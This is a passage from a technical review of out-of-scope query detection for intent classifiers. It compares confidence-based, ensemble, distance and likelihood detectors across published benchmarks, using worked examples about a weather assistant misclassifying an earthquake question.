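The detector raised about 75 false alarms in each test. If the near test had also contained 1,000 out-of-scope queries, the detector would have caught about 784 of them, and precision would have been 784/(784 + 75), or about 91%. The difference in the number of out-of-scope queries therefore accounts for about 13 of the 14 points between the two precision figures. It does not affect the recall gap, because recall is calculated from the out-of-scope queries alone.

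On BANKING77-OOS, by contrast, RoBERTa's precision with five examples per intent was 46.3% in the near test and 68.7% in the far test. Set size can't explain this difference, because the near and far sets have about 1,080 and 1,000 queries. The same arithmetic gives about 1,040 false alarms among 2,000 supported requests at the near-domain threshold and about 430 at the far-domain threshold. An operator who used the near-domain threshold would turn away more than half of supported requests.

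### High confidence without the shared words

The near-domain requests were hard to flag because the classifiers were confident about them. On the banking development set, the confidence scores for these requests were mixed in with those for supported requests, while most far-domain queries scored lower. More training data didn't fix this, as RoBERTa became more confident about near-domain requests when Zhang and colleagues trained it on all 50 available examples per intent. It also repeatedly made the same mistakes, such as labelling questions about a bill's due date as questions about its balance.

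The researchers tested whether shared keywords, such as "bill" in both kinds of question, caused the confusion. They took the pairs of intents that RoBERTa confused most often, found the five words that each pair shared most, and masked those words in the development queries. RoBERTa still confused most of the pairs. One due-date question became "i … to … what day i … to … my water …", and the classifier still labelled it as a question about a bill's balance, with a confidence of 0.84.

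The classifier can therefore make the error without the most common shared words. It's harder to tell what it relied on instead, because the masking leaves some clues, such as "water", in place. A sentence full of gaps is also unlike anything in the training data, so a high score on it may be weak evidence of how the model treats normal queries.

### Results graded by distance

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) measured how detection changes as texts move further from the scope, in more detail than a split into near and far allows. They trained RoBERTa to sort HuffPost news headlines into seven topics, then tested eight detectors on sets of increasingly different texts, grouped as near, far and distinct. The table gives the AUROC for MSP and for a nearest-neighbour score, which measures how far a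 text's representation is from those of the training examples. The nearest-neighbour score was the best detector on each of these sets.

| OOD texts | Level | Average words | MSP | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines on ten other topics | near | 10 | 0.742 | 0.801 |
| Tweets | near | 30 | 0.748 | 0.929 |
| SST-2 film reviews | far | 10 | 0.842 | 0.964 |
| Yelp business reviews | far | 133 | 0.953 | 0.995 |
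| IMDB film reviews | far | 231 | 0.966 | 0.998 |
| Texts in other languages | distinct | 19 | 0.951 | 0.996 |

Headlines on other topics were the hardest set for seven of the eight detectors, and no detector scored above 0.801 on them. Some of the improvement further down the table probably comes from length, since the training headlines average ten words and the easiest reviews are more than ten times as long. But the SST-2 reviews are as short as the headlines, and they were still easier to detect than headlines on other topics, by 10 points for MSP and 16 for the nearest-neighbour score.

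Baran and colleagues also made nonsense headlines by drawing words at random from the real headlines on each topic. When the words came from the seven supported topics, the detectors hardly separated the nonsense from real headlines, with an AUROC of 0.590 for MSP and 0.676 for the nearest-neighbour score. When the words came from the other ten topics, MSP reached 0.805, higher than on real headlines about those topics. So these detectors respond largely to vocabulary. They could miss an earthquake question for the same reason if it contains words common in the weather assistant's usual queries, such as "warning", "tonight" and "coast".

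Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026) describe a finer scale with four levels in their paper on *OpenAutoNLU*, a software library for training text classifiers, and credit the idea to Baran and colleagues. The weather examples here are illustrative.

| Level | Source of the OOD examples | For a weather assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Close | held-out class from the same broad category as a supported one | river levels |
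| Mid | held-out class from another category in the same dataset | setting an alarm |
| Far | a different dataset on a different subject | a declined bank card |
| Very far | computer-generated gibberish | random letters |

The earthquake question could be close or mid, depending on whether whoever organised the intents included a category for natural hazards. That makes the close level the most interesting for near-domain detection, but it is not included in the library's evaluation. The test sets contain equal numbers of mid, far and very-far examples, and Arshinov and colleagues report a single combined score for all three levels.

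That score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the library's best result on BANKING77 was 0.433. Set size may again help explain why the score is so low even though a third of the OOD examples are gibberish. The test has only about as many OOD examples as one of the larger supported intents has test queries. If there were 600 supported requests and 15 unsupported ones, a detector that caught all 15 and wrongly flagged 5% of the supported requests would raise 30 false alarms and have an F1 of only 0.5. The published score therefore can't show how detection varies with distance.

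### Training on the unsupported topics

The gap between near and far can reverse if the detector's training data includes examples of near-domain topics. In *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023) describe the detector behind IBM's chatbot-building platform, which has more than 10,000 customers. Those customers expect a chatbot to recognise relevant but unsupported topics. To test this, the researchers assembled a benchmark from eight public datasets. Where a dataset had no near-domain examples, they relabelled enough of its intents as out of scope to cover about a quarter of the training data. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they kept the relabelled queries in the training set.

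They compared two ways of using these examples. One adds "out of scope" to the classifier as an extra class. The other, which IBM adopted, lowers the classifier's confidence based on how far the query is from the nearest training example, and lowers it further if that example is out of scope.

| Method | Recall on near-domain queries | Recall on far-domain queries |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 92.8% | 32.7% |
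| Lowered confidence | 80.8% | 71.4% |

The extra class worked very well on the topics it had been trained on but missed two-thirds of everything else. Some datasets have no far-domain test queries, so the columns average over different datasets and the drop from left to right is only approximate. The comparison between methods in the far-domain column is more reliable because both were tested on the same data. An operator who adds a few hundred earthquake questions to the training set can expect to catch more earthquake questions, but the detector may still miss questions about volcanoes or insurance.

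Both methods did much worse on HINT3, a collection of real customer messages to three companies' chatbots with only a few hundred training examples each. IBM's method had a recall of 54.9%, and the extra-class method had a recall of 41.2%.

In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) split BANKING77 into 38 supported and 39 unsupported intents and tested several detectors on Llama 2 7B, an open language model from 2023, without retraining it. MSP had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and a score based on distance from the supported requests reached 0.67. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal representations of both supported and unsupported examples reached 0.96. When its threshold was set to catch 95% of unsupported requests, it wrongly flagged about 18% of supported ones.

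This linear classifier is much like an oracle because it was trained on examples of unsupported requests. Its success shows that Llama's representation contained the information needed to separate supported from unsupported requests, and that the other scores failed to use it. The low MSP result is not very surprising, because the model had never been trained on the 38 supported intents and there was little reason to expect its confidence to depend on them. The unsupported training examples probably came from the same 39 intents as the unsupported test queries. If so, the 0.96 estimates performance on unsupported topics that the operator has already thought of.

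### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods that train only on supported intents have improved on MSP, but their published scores need careful interpretation. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits an ellipsoid around each supported intent in the classifier's representation and flags any query that falls outside all of them. In its BANKING77 tests, all queries come from that dataset, so every unsupported request is near-domain. When only a quarter of the intents were supported, the method's overall accuracy was 85.8%.

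About 75% of the queries in that test are unsupported, so a system that flagged every query would be about 75% accurate. MSP scored only 40.4%, though with a fixed threshold of 0.5 that was not tuned to the data. When three-quarters of the intents were supported, MSP scored 74.2% and the ellipsoid method 82.0%, a much smaller gap.

Zou and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B the list of 19 supported intents and told it to answer "unknown" if none applied. Its accuracy was 23.6%. At that accuracy, it could have flagged at most 31% of the unsupported requests, and only by getting every supported request wrong, so the true share was probably far lower. Additional training on supported requests raised accuracy only to 26.0%. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would respond to the same prompt.

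*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher F1 scores, between 91.2% and 96.6%, for unsupported requests on BANKING77. However, every test set also included CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries, almost none of which are about banking. When three-quarters of the intents were supported, these far-domain queries made up about 60% of the unsupported requests, and F1 was 91.2%. If the detector caught every far-domain query and raised no false alarms, it could have reached this score while catching just under 60% of the near-domain requests. Its actual near-domain recall may be much higher, but the pooled score doesn't rule out recall this low.

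Detection scores are lower on real customer messages. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) combines a small intent classifier with Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model fine-tuned to make the final decision when the classifier is uncertain. On the HINT3 collection, out-of-scope recall was 84% for a mattress shop's chatbot, 74% for a fitness-supplement shop's and 75% for a gaming company's. In-scope accuracy was 76%, 83% and 56%, in the same order. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from Qian and colleagues at IBM, who used the same collection but also held out some intents that the chatbots normally support.

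Zaera and colleagues then tested the system on 6,492 messages from their own company's assistant, which has 42 intents. When the language model made every decision, the system caught 70% of the out-of-scope messages, but about half of the messages it flagged were in scope. Neither collection separates near-domain messages from far-domain ones. If far-domain messages are easier to detect here too, recall on near-domain ones is lower than these averages.

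## Classifier confidence as a detector

Many of the results above use MSP, a classifier's probability for its top intent. Researchers compute several other scores from the same output. These scores depend on how well a query fits the classifier's existing intents, so an earthquake question can go undetected if it resembles one of those intents much more than the others.

### Three scores from the same logits

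For each query, an intent classifier computes one number per intent, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits, z_1 to z_K, into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Three common detection scores use either these probabilities or the logits directly.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers | More suspect when |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | max_k p_k | If one of the K intents is right, how probable is the best one? | low |
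| Entropy | −Σ_k p_k log p_k | How evenly is the probability spread over the K intents? | high |
| Energy | −log Σ_k exp(z_k) | How large are the logits, with the largest counting most? | high |

Suppose the weather assistant's classifier now has four intents and produces the invented logits below for two queries. One is the earthquake question, and the other is vague but in scope.

| Query | Storm warning | Current conditions | Forecast | Past weather |
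|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was that an earthquake just now? | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Should I be worried about the weather? | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

For the earthquake question, exp(6.0) is about 403 and the four exponentials add up to about 417, so "storm warning" gets a probability of 403/417, or 0.97. For the vague question, the same intent gets 7.4/19.6, or 0.38. With natural logarithms, the three scores are:

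| Score | Earthquake question | Vague weather question |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Energy | −6.03 | −2.97 |

If the system accepts queries with an MSP of at least 0.7, it accepts the earthquake question as a request for a storm warning and flags the vague one. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to accept the vague question also accepts the earthquake question. Entropy and energy rank the two queries in the same wrong order. The earthquake question's MSP of 0.97 shows only that "storm warning" fits it much better than the other three intents do.

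Energy can differ from MSP and entropy because those two scores use softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If all four earthquake logits were lower by 4, at 2.0, −2.0, −2.5 and −3.5, MSP would still be 0.97 and entropy 0.17. But energy would rise to −2.03, making the query look more suspect than the vague question, at −2.97. This helps only if unfamiliar queries tend to produce small logits. Ordinary classifier training doesn't require that, since its loss depends only on the probabilities.

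Operators sometimes try to correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. Dividing by 2 lowers the earthquake question's MSP to 0.77 and the vague question's to 0.32, but the earthquake question still wrongly scores higher.

### Splitting uncertainty with an ensemble

A classifier may spread its probability across several classes because the query is ambiguous or because the training data does not determine how to classify it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, while epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right.

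One way to estimate the two is to train an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. With M networks giving predictions p_1 to p_M, the split is:

H(average of the p_m) = average of the H(p_m) + I(Y; θ)

H is entropy. The left side is the total uncertainty, and the first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The last term is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the predicted intent Y and the choice of network θ. It is zero when all the networks make the same prediction and grows as their predictions diverge.

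The invented examples below use two networks and four intents.

| Predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give "storm warning" 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Both spread probability as for the vague question | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
| One gives "storm warning" 0.97, the other "current conditions" 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

Epistemic uncertainty therefore avoids one of MSP's mistakes, because it doesn't flag the vague question when the networks all make the same uncertain prediction. It flags the earthquake question only if the networks' predictions differ. If the networks have all learned to associate urgent questions about the present with storm warnings, the epistemic score is zero and the system accepts the question.

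The size of the ensemble also limits the score, because disagreement among M networks can add at most log M to the uncertainty, which is 0.69 for two networks (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026, *Position*). Queries that differ in how unfamiliar they are can therefore get similar scores near the limit. However, this limit doesn't by itself make a detector bad, since detection only requires out-of-scope queries to score higher than in-scope ones.

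### What confidence ignores and what it can detect

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* gives a theoretical reason to prefer confidence for detecting new topics. Arora and colleagues divide an input x into semantic features s, such as "storm" and "coast", and background features b, such as fishing slang. Only s depends on the label y. Bayes' rule then gives:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p(y)
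= p(b|y) p(s|y) p(y)
∝ p(s|y) p(y)

The second line also assumes that the two kinds of feature are independent within each class. The background term drops out in the third line because p(b|y) is the same for every label. If only the style changes, an ideal classifier's confidence stays the same, so the classifier should accept a storm question in fishing slang. A likelihood score measures how probable the whole text is, so it also depends on b and may flag the same question.

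The derivation doesn't guarantee that confidence will fall when the topic is new. The classifier computes its confidence in an intent by dividing p(s|y) p(y) for that intent by the sum over all intents, so any factor common to all of them cancels out. Suppose the four weather intents are equally common, and the earthquake question's semantic features have a probability of 97 in a billion under "storm warning" and 1 in a billion under each of the others. The confidence in "storm warning" is then 97/(97 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 0.97. An ordinary storm question with probabilities of 97 in a thousand and 1 in a thousand gets the same confidence, although its features are a million times more probable among the assistant's queries.

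Arora and colleagues compared confidence and likelihood as OOD detectors in a simulation where they knew the true distributions, so training errors couldn't affect the result. They drew two classes from Gaussian distributions with 200 features, 40 semantic and 160 background, and varied how many semantic features the OOD examples shared with the in-distribution ones. Both methods separated the two groups almost perfectly when they shared no semantic features, and did no better than chance when they shared all of them. In between, confidence generally did better. When only the background changed, larger changes didn't make confidence a better detector.

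A near-domain query is like an example that shares some semantic features with in-scope examples. The simulation suggests that detection gets harder as queries get closer to the system's scope, even for an ideal classifier, so better training alone can't remove the difficulty.

The ranking was similar on real text. Arora and colleagues used the HuffPost and Wikipedia tests described earlier to compare MSP from RoBERTa with perplexity from GPT-2, a language model of about the same size. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the words in a text.

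| In-distribution | OOD | MSP (AUROC) | Perplexity (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost, five most frequent classes | the other 36 | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Wikipedia, four classes | the other ten | 0.888 | 0.754 |

Classifier confidence helps detect new topics, more than perplexity does. It is still far from reliable, since MSP ranks about one in five HuffPost pairs in the wrong order.

A further test started with the 40 most frequent HuffPost classes as in-distribution and moved ten at a time to the OOD side. MSP became a better detector as more classes moved. This fits the simulation, but the classifier also had fewer labels to choose from after each move, which may have made its confidence easier to interpret.

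MSP did worse on examples that people or programs had designed to look familiar. For one set, annotators reversed the opinion in film reviews with as few changes as possible. On these reviews, MSP had an AUROC of 0.637, perplexity 0.535 and the word-count oracle 0.775. The edited reviews still had one of the two supported labels, so they resemble the earthquake question only in that they share most of their words with familiar texts.

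Arora and colleagues attribute many of these failures to spurious features, which correlated with a label during training but don't determine it in general. A weather classifier could similarly learn to rely on "just now" and "is it safe" if most of its training examples with those phrases were about storms. It would then be confident about an earthquake question that contained them.

### Uncertainty about the label and about membership

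In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that these failures are inherent in confidence scores, which use uncertainty about the label as a stand-in for uncertainty about whether the input came from the reference distribution. Such a score fails when an in-distribution input is ambiguous or when an OOD input strongly resembles one class.

They demonstrated the second failure with a small image classifier trained only on cars and trucks. It confidently labelled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. On a larger scale, classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K did about as well as chance at detecting pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of its 1,000 classes.

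*ImageNet-OOD* examines the first failure using ImageNet-1K images that human annotators had given more than one label. A picture with several objects can fit several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose. These images had much higher average uncertainty than other in-distribution images, and confidence scores separated them from the new classes in the ImageNet-OOD dataset with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This comparison deliberately uses the most ambiguous in-distribution images, so it understates how well confidence works on an ordinary mixture, but it shows which legitimate inputs a strict threshold would reject. In the weather assistant, these would be vague questions and messages that combine two requests.

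Li and colleagues also tested 14 image classifiers on three OOD sets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images, and entropy, energy and the largest logit each accepted over 60% on average. On *ImageNet-OOD*, which contains new classes with little change in background, MSP's error was 83% for a small network and 56% for the largest model, which was trained on internet-scale image data.

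More accurate classifiers were generally better detectors. Some models did especially well because their pretraining had included the larger ImageNet collection from which the *ImageNet-OOD* pictures come. This is mildly encouraging for text, since pretrained language models have already learned from a lot of writing about earthquakes. But the larger ImageNet collection includes labels for the new classes, whereas ordinary text pretraining doesn't label earthquakes as a separate intent.

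Their language results should be interpreted differently. They used BART, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The OOD examples were pairs from SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions, and all four scores accepted at least 95% of them.

An operator might want a detector to accept inputs from a new source if the classifier still handles them well. SNLI has the same task and labels as Multi-NLI, and Arora and colleagues class the change between them as mainly a background shift. When they trained RoBERTa on Multi-NLI, its accuracy was 84.8% on that dataset and 80.4% on SNLI. MSP barely separated the two datasets, with an AUROC of 0.561, but rejecting the SNLI pairs because they came from captions would have discarded mostly correct answers.

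Other pairs of datasets show the same pattern. A RoBERTa model trained on RTE, another sentence-pair dataset, was 6.9 percentage points more accurate on SNLI than on RTE's own test data. MSP's AUROC for detecting SNLI was 0.451, slightly worse than chance. MSP failed to detect the change in source, but it may still have been a good guide to whether the classifier would be right.

Li and colleagues' other language test used QNLI, which pairs questions with Wikipedia sentences that may answer them. In the detailed results, the four scores accepted between 83% and 88% of these pairs, but the main text gives a figure above 92%. The case for rejecting them is stronger because the classifier's training task did not involve answering questions.

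Neither test holds out a topic from within the classifier's domain, so both are weak evidence about earthquake questions. The *ImageNet-OOD* results are closer to that situation, and the banking experiments of Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues are closer still. In the banking experiments, MSP caught most unsupported requests but missed some, so label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty were related but not the same.

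### Does epistemic uncertainty solve the problem?

One criticism of MSP is that it measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends model (epistemic) uncertainty as the "premier method" for OOD detection because it directly measures the model's knowledge about a prediction. On this view, epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero within the training set and high outside it.

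Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty does not measure whether a query is OOD, because it shrinks as in-distribution data grow. With unlimited storm and forecast questions, the training data would determine the model's parameters almost completely and no epistemic uncertainty would be left, but earthquake questions would still be out of scope.

In one experiment, a final layer was trained to sort images into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and the range of parameter values that fitted the data was approximated. As the training set grew, this range narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single fixed model.

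The objection holds if the in-distribution data eventually determine every parameter that affects the new input. That is plausible for a single layer with three classes. But a large network may have many parameter settings that agree on all weather questions and disagree on other subjects, and more weather questions wouldn't rule any of them out. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) makes the related point that model uncertainty shouldn't decrease far from the training data, because those data give too little information about whether the model is correct there. Many assistants also have only about a hundred examples per intent, which is far from unlimited data.

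This defence is strongest for far-domain queries. For a closer query, such as a question about earthquakes, training examples about storms may lead the networks to agree on a wrong intent.

Aldomà and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty worked poorly even for quite distant inputs. They trained five networks on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but so did many CIFAR-10 images, and the epistemic part wasn't systematically higher for the house numbers. When the researchers used each score to remove the most suspect images and measured accuracy on the rest, epistemic uncertainty did worse than all the other scores they compared, including aleatoric uncertainty and MSP.

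One reason may be that epistemic uncertainty rose with aleatoric uncertainty in this experiment, although the formula adds them as if they were independent. When an image is hard to classify, the networks can also disagree more about it. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a system also needs to estimate how probable the input itself is, which requires a different type of detector.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images more reliably than the two other epistemic measures tested. This is compatible with the other, seemingly less favourable result, which came from comparing epistemic uncertainty with simpler scores. The paper also notes that the ranking can depend on the kind of shift, including whether the OOD data are near or far.

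### Averaging over many predictions

Bayesian methods average over many plausible models instead of relying on one. *Distribution Calibration for Out-of-Domain Detection with Bayesian Approximation* (2022) applied this idea to intent detection. Wu, Zeng and colleagues trained the same classifier with different random seeds and found that the resulting models could give very different predictions for the same out-of-scope query. One might assign high probability to a single intent while another spread its probability widely. Predictions for in-scope queries were much more consistent.

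Training a whole ensemble takes a lot of compute. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs the query through a single network many times, randomly switching off part of it each time, and averages the outputs. For a BERT classifier on CLINC150, this raised out-of-scope recall with MSP from 50.5% to 69.6%, and F1 from 52.8% to 71.3%.

The gain looks smaller next to a better baseline. Entropy already had an F1 of 69.0% without averaging, and dropout raised it to 72.9%. MSP's result also depended on the threshold, so it may have improved partly because averaging shifted the confidences relative to that threshold.

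Wu and colleagues argue that averaging enough predictions brings the result for an out-of-scope query close to a uniform distribution, in which every intent is equally probable. In their measurements, averaging moved the predictions toward uniform but left them well short of it. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform, which is zero for a uniform distribution and at most about 5.01 with 150 intents, fell from 3.63 with one pass to 2.27 with 100 passes and 2.24 with 1,000. Averaging still made out-of-scope predictions easier to tell apart from in-scope ones, whose divergence was 4.30 after 1,000 passes. The gap between the two groups grew from 1.11 with one pass to 2.06 with 1,000.

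### Making confidence fall with distance

Averaging several networks' predictions can't help if every network makes the same confident mistake, as Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) note in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. They propose making a single network's confidence fall as a query gets further from the training data. One of their examples is a chatbot for a weather service.

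Their argument starts from the worst case. A classifier learns nothing about the correct labels outside its domain, so they ask which prediction would limit the damage if those labels were as unfavourable as possible. For common measures of prediction error, the answer is:

p(y|x) = P(in) × p(y|x, in) + P(out) × 1/K

P(in) is the probability that the query belongs to the domain, P(out) is 1 − P(in), and K is the number of intents. If the earthquake question has a P(in) of 0.1, its top probability becomes 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.32. If the vague question is certainly in domain, its top probability stays at 0.38, so MSP now puts the two in the right order.

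The correction works because P(in) supplies the missing information. This largely supports Li and colleagues' point, since P(in) is what an OOD detector is supposed to estimate, and the formula doesn't provide a way to do that.

Liu and colleagues approximate it with the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP limits how much each hidden layer can distort distances, which helps keep very different inputs from getting almost the same representation. It also replaces the usual output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples.

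Two later comparisons tested SNGP alongside ensembles and dropout. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024) used BERT on CLINC150 in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with separate tests for near and far out-of-distribution inputs. The figures are AUROCs.

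| Method | CLINC150 queries | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.897 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.938 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Ensemble | 0.964 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| SNGP | 0.969 | 0.752 | 0.767 |

On CLINC150, all three alternatives clearly improved on the single network. The gains may come largely from far-domain queries, which the study doesn't score separately. The ensemble gained four percentage points on the far ImageNet test but less than one on the near test, where SNGP did worse than the single network. SNGP also did worse when the system could decline to classify the images it was least certain about, so the modified network may simply have been a weaker classifier.

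The near out-of-distribution (OOD) test for ImageNet includes SSB-hard, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found many mislabelled images. Results from images may also not carry over to text. Ensembles can help detect near-OOD data. On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues' ensemble raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.872 to 0.901.

Some of the remaining error comes from how a score summarises the networks' predictions. An alternative score takes the range of probabilities the networks give each class and measures the difference between the largest and smallest entropy of any distribution within those ranges. This raised the near ImageNet AUROC from 0.783 to 0.800 with the same ten trained networks as the ordinary ensemble. The best method in the study, which trains its networks differently, reached 0.806. Temperature scaling on a single network reached 0.788, slightly better than the ordinary ensemble,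 with much less computation.

SNGP has a more basic problem with near-domain queries. Liu and colleagues require uncertainty to increase with a meaningful distance from the training examples, and they suggest measuring that distance between sentences by similarity in meaning. By that standard, a question about an earthquake on the coast is closer to a question about a storm there than a recipe request is, so the earthquake question should receive a lower uncertainty score than the recipe request.

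Their worst-case argument also leaves out OOD classes that are closely related to a known class, such as pickup trucks for a classifier that recognises trucks. Liu and colleagues say that a non-uniform prediction can be sensible for such classes, since the known label may be partly right. Similarly, "storm warning" could be partly right for an earthquake question, because both concern an urgent natural hazard. But an operator whose system doesn't cover earthquakes would still want it to flag the question as off-topic.

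## Distance and likelihood as detectors

Liu and colleagues' correction needs an estimate of P(in), the probability that a query belongs to the assistant's domain. Distance scores approximate this probability better than classifier confidence does, because they measure how far a query's representation is from those of the training queries. Likelihood scores use a language model to measure how probable the query's text is. Both can flag an earthquake question as off-topic even when one weather intent fits it far better than the others.

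### Distance to the supported intents

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query is from an intent's average, relative to how much queries normally vary in each direction. It uses the vector z that a network computes for the query, usually in the last layer before the output. For each intent k, the method averages the vectors of the training queries to get a mean μ_k. It also estimates a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all intents, which describes how queries vary around their intent's mean. The distance to intent k, in its usual squared form, is:

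MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The detection score is the query's distance to the closest intent, and a higher score suggests that the query is off-topic. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions with low variance. For example, a deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score in a direction with a variance of 4, but 2²/0.25 = 16 in a direction with a variance of 0.25.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that this score often fails on near-OOD inputs. Many directions have nothing to do with the class, and their contributions can swamp the few that do. The relative Mahalanobis distance therefore subtracts the distance to a background distribution, a single Gaussian fitted to all the training queries without their labels:

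RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD_0(z)

The invented example below has two features and two equally common intents. The first feature reflects topic, with a mean of 3 for one intent and −3 for the other. The second reflects style, with a mean of 0 for both. Within each intent, both features have a variance of 1. When the two intents are pooled, the topic feature's variance rises to 1 + 3² = 10, while the style feature's stays at 1.

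| Query | Topic | Style | Distance to closest intent | Distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was that an earthquake just now? | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| A storm question in fishing slang | 3 | 3.5 | 12.25 | 13.15 | −0.9 |

The storm question's unusual style makes it more suspect than the earthquake question by plain distance. That style adds the same amount to both distances, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect, and the earthquake question becomes more suspect. For Gaussians, ranking queries by the difference is the same as ranking them by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the vector is under the closest intent and under the background.

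Ren and colleagues simulated data in which only one of many features separated the two groups. The AUROC was 0.831 with the plain distance and 1.00 with the relative one. The gain was smaller on real photographs, where the AUROC rose from 0.750 to 0.811 with CIFAR-100 as in-distribution and CIFAR-10 as OOD. These two sets differed clearly in the 120 directions with the most variance but hardly at all in the others.

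Their results for BERT on CLINC150 depended on whether they had first fine-tuned it to classify the intents. Without fine-tuning, the model produced no intent probabilities, so they couldn't compute MSP.

| BERT model | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 0.755 | 0.920 | |
| Fine-tuned on the intents | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help separate in-scope queries from OOD ones, which leaves little for the relative distance to correct. But fine-tuning only rewards features that separate the supported intents, so it could also remove the features that distinguish an earthquake from a storm. CLINC150's mixture of out-of-scope queries is a poor test of whether it does.

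Further training can also make a detector worse while the classifier improves. On a benchmark of bacterial DNA, a network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% during training, while the AUROC of its plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative Mahalanobis distance improved along with accuracy. An operator who retrains an intent classifier therefore needs to test the detector again.

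### Distance to individual examples

A single Gaussian may fit an intent badly if its queries form separate clusters, such as warnings about wind, snow and floods. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't need a Gaussian. It scores a query by the distance from its vector to the k-th closest training vector, z_(k):

s(q) = ‖z(q) − z_(k)‖

With k = 1, one mislabelled earthquake question in the training data would make similar questions look normal. A larger k reduces this risk. The k-nearest-neighbour distance performed best in Baran and colleagues' tests on headlines.

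The same distance can be normal for a varied intent and unusual for a narrow one. The local outlier factor (LOF) adjusts for this by comparing the density of training examples around a query with the density around its neighbours:

LOF(q) = (average density around the neighbours of q) / (density around q)

Density here is roughly 1 divided by the average distance to the k nearest neighbours. If a query is 2 units from its neighbours and those neighbours are 0.5 units from their own, its LOF is 2/0.5 = 4, which suggests an outlier. If the neighbours are also 2 units from their own, the LOF is 1.

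Gangal and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.814 for LOF on ROSTD. When they trained the classifier with a loss that enforces a margin between intents, the AUROC rose to 0.956. On SNIPS, the same change raised it from 0.797 to 0.904. The LOF formula did not change, so the improvement came from how training arranged the vectors.

### Missing features and irrelevant ones

A distance score can't separate earthquake questions from storm questions if the network gives them the same vectors. Li and colleagues showed this with a small image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. But when they used Mahalanobis distance to detect photographs of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the dogs' vectors overlapped almost entirely with the cats'.

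To measure how much information was missing in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear oracle classifier on feature vectors from both in-distribution and OOD images. They used four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and three OOD sets: new object classes, textures, and plant and animal species. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate the harder OOD sets from the in-distribution images. They call the shortfall, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, an irreducible error for any method that uses those features.

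This error shrank slowly as models grew. The largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an error of more than 5% on the new classes in *ImageNet-OOD*. A non-linear oracle might have done better, but the actual detectors consistently did worse than even the linear oracle.

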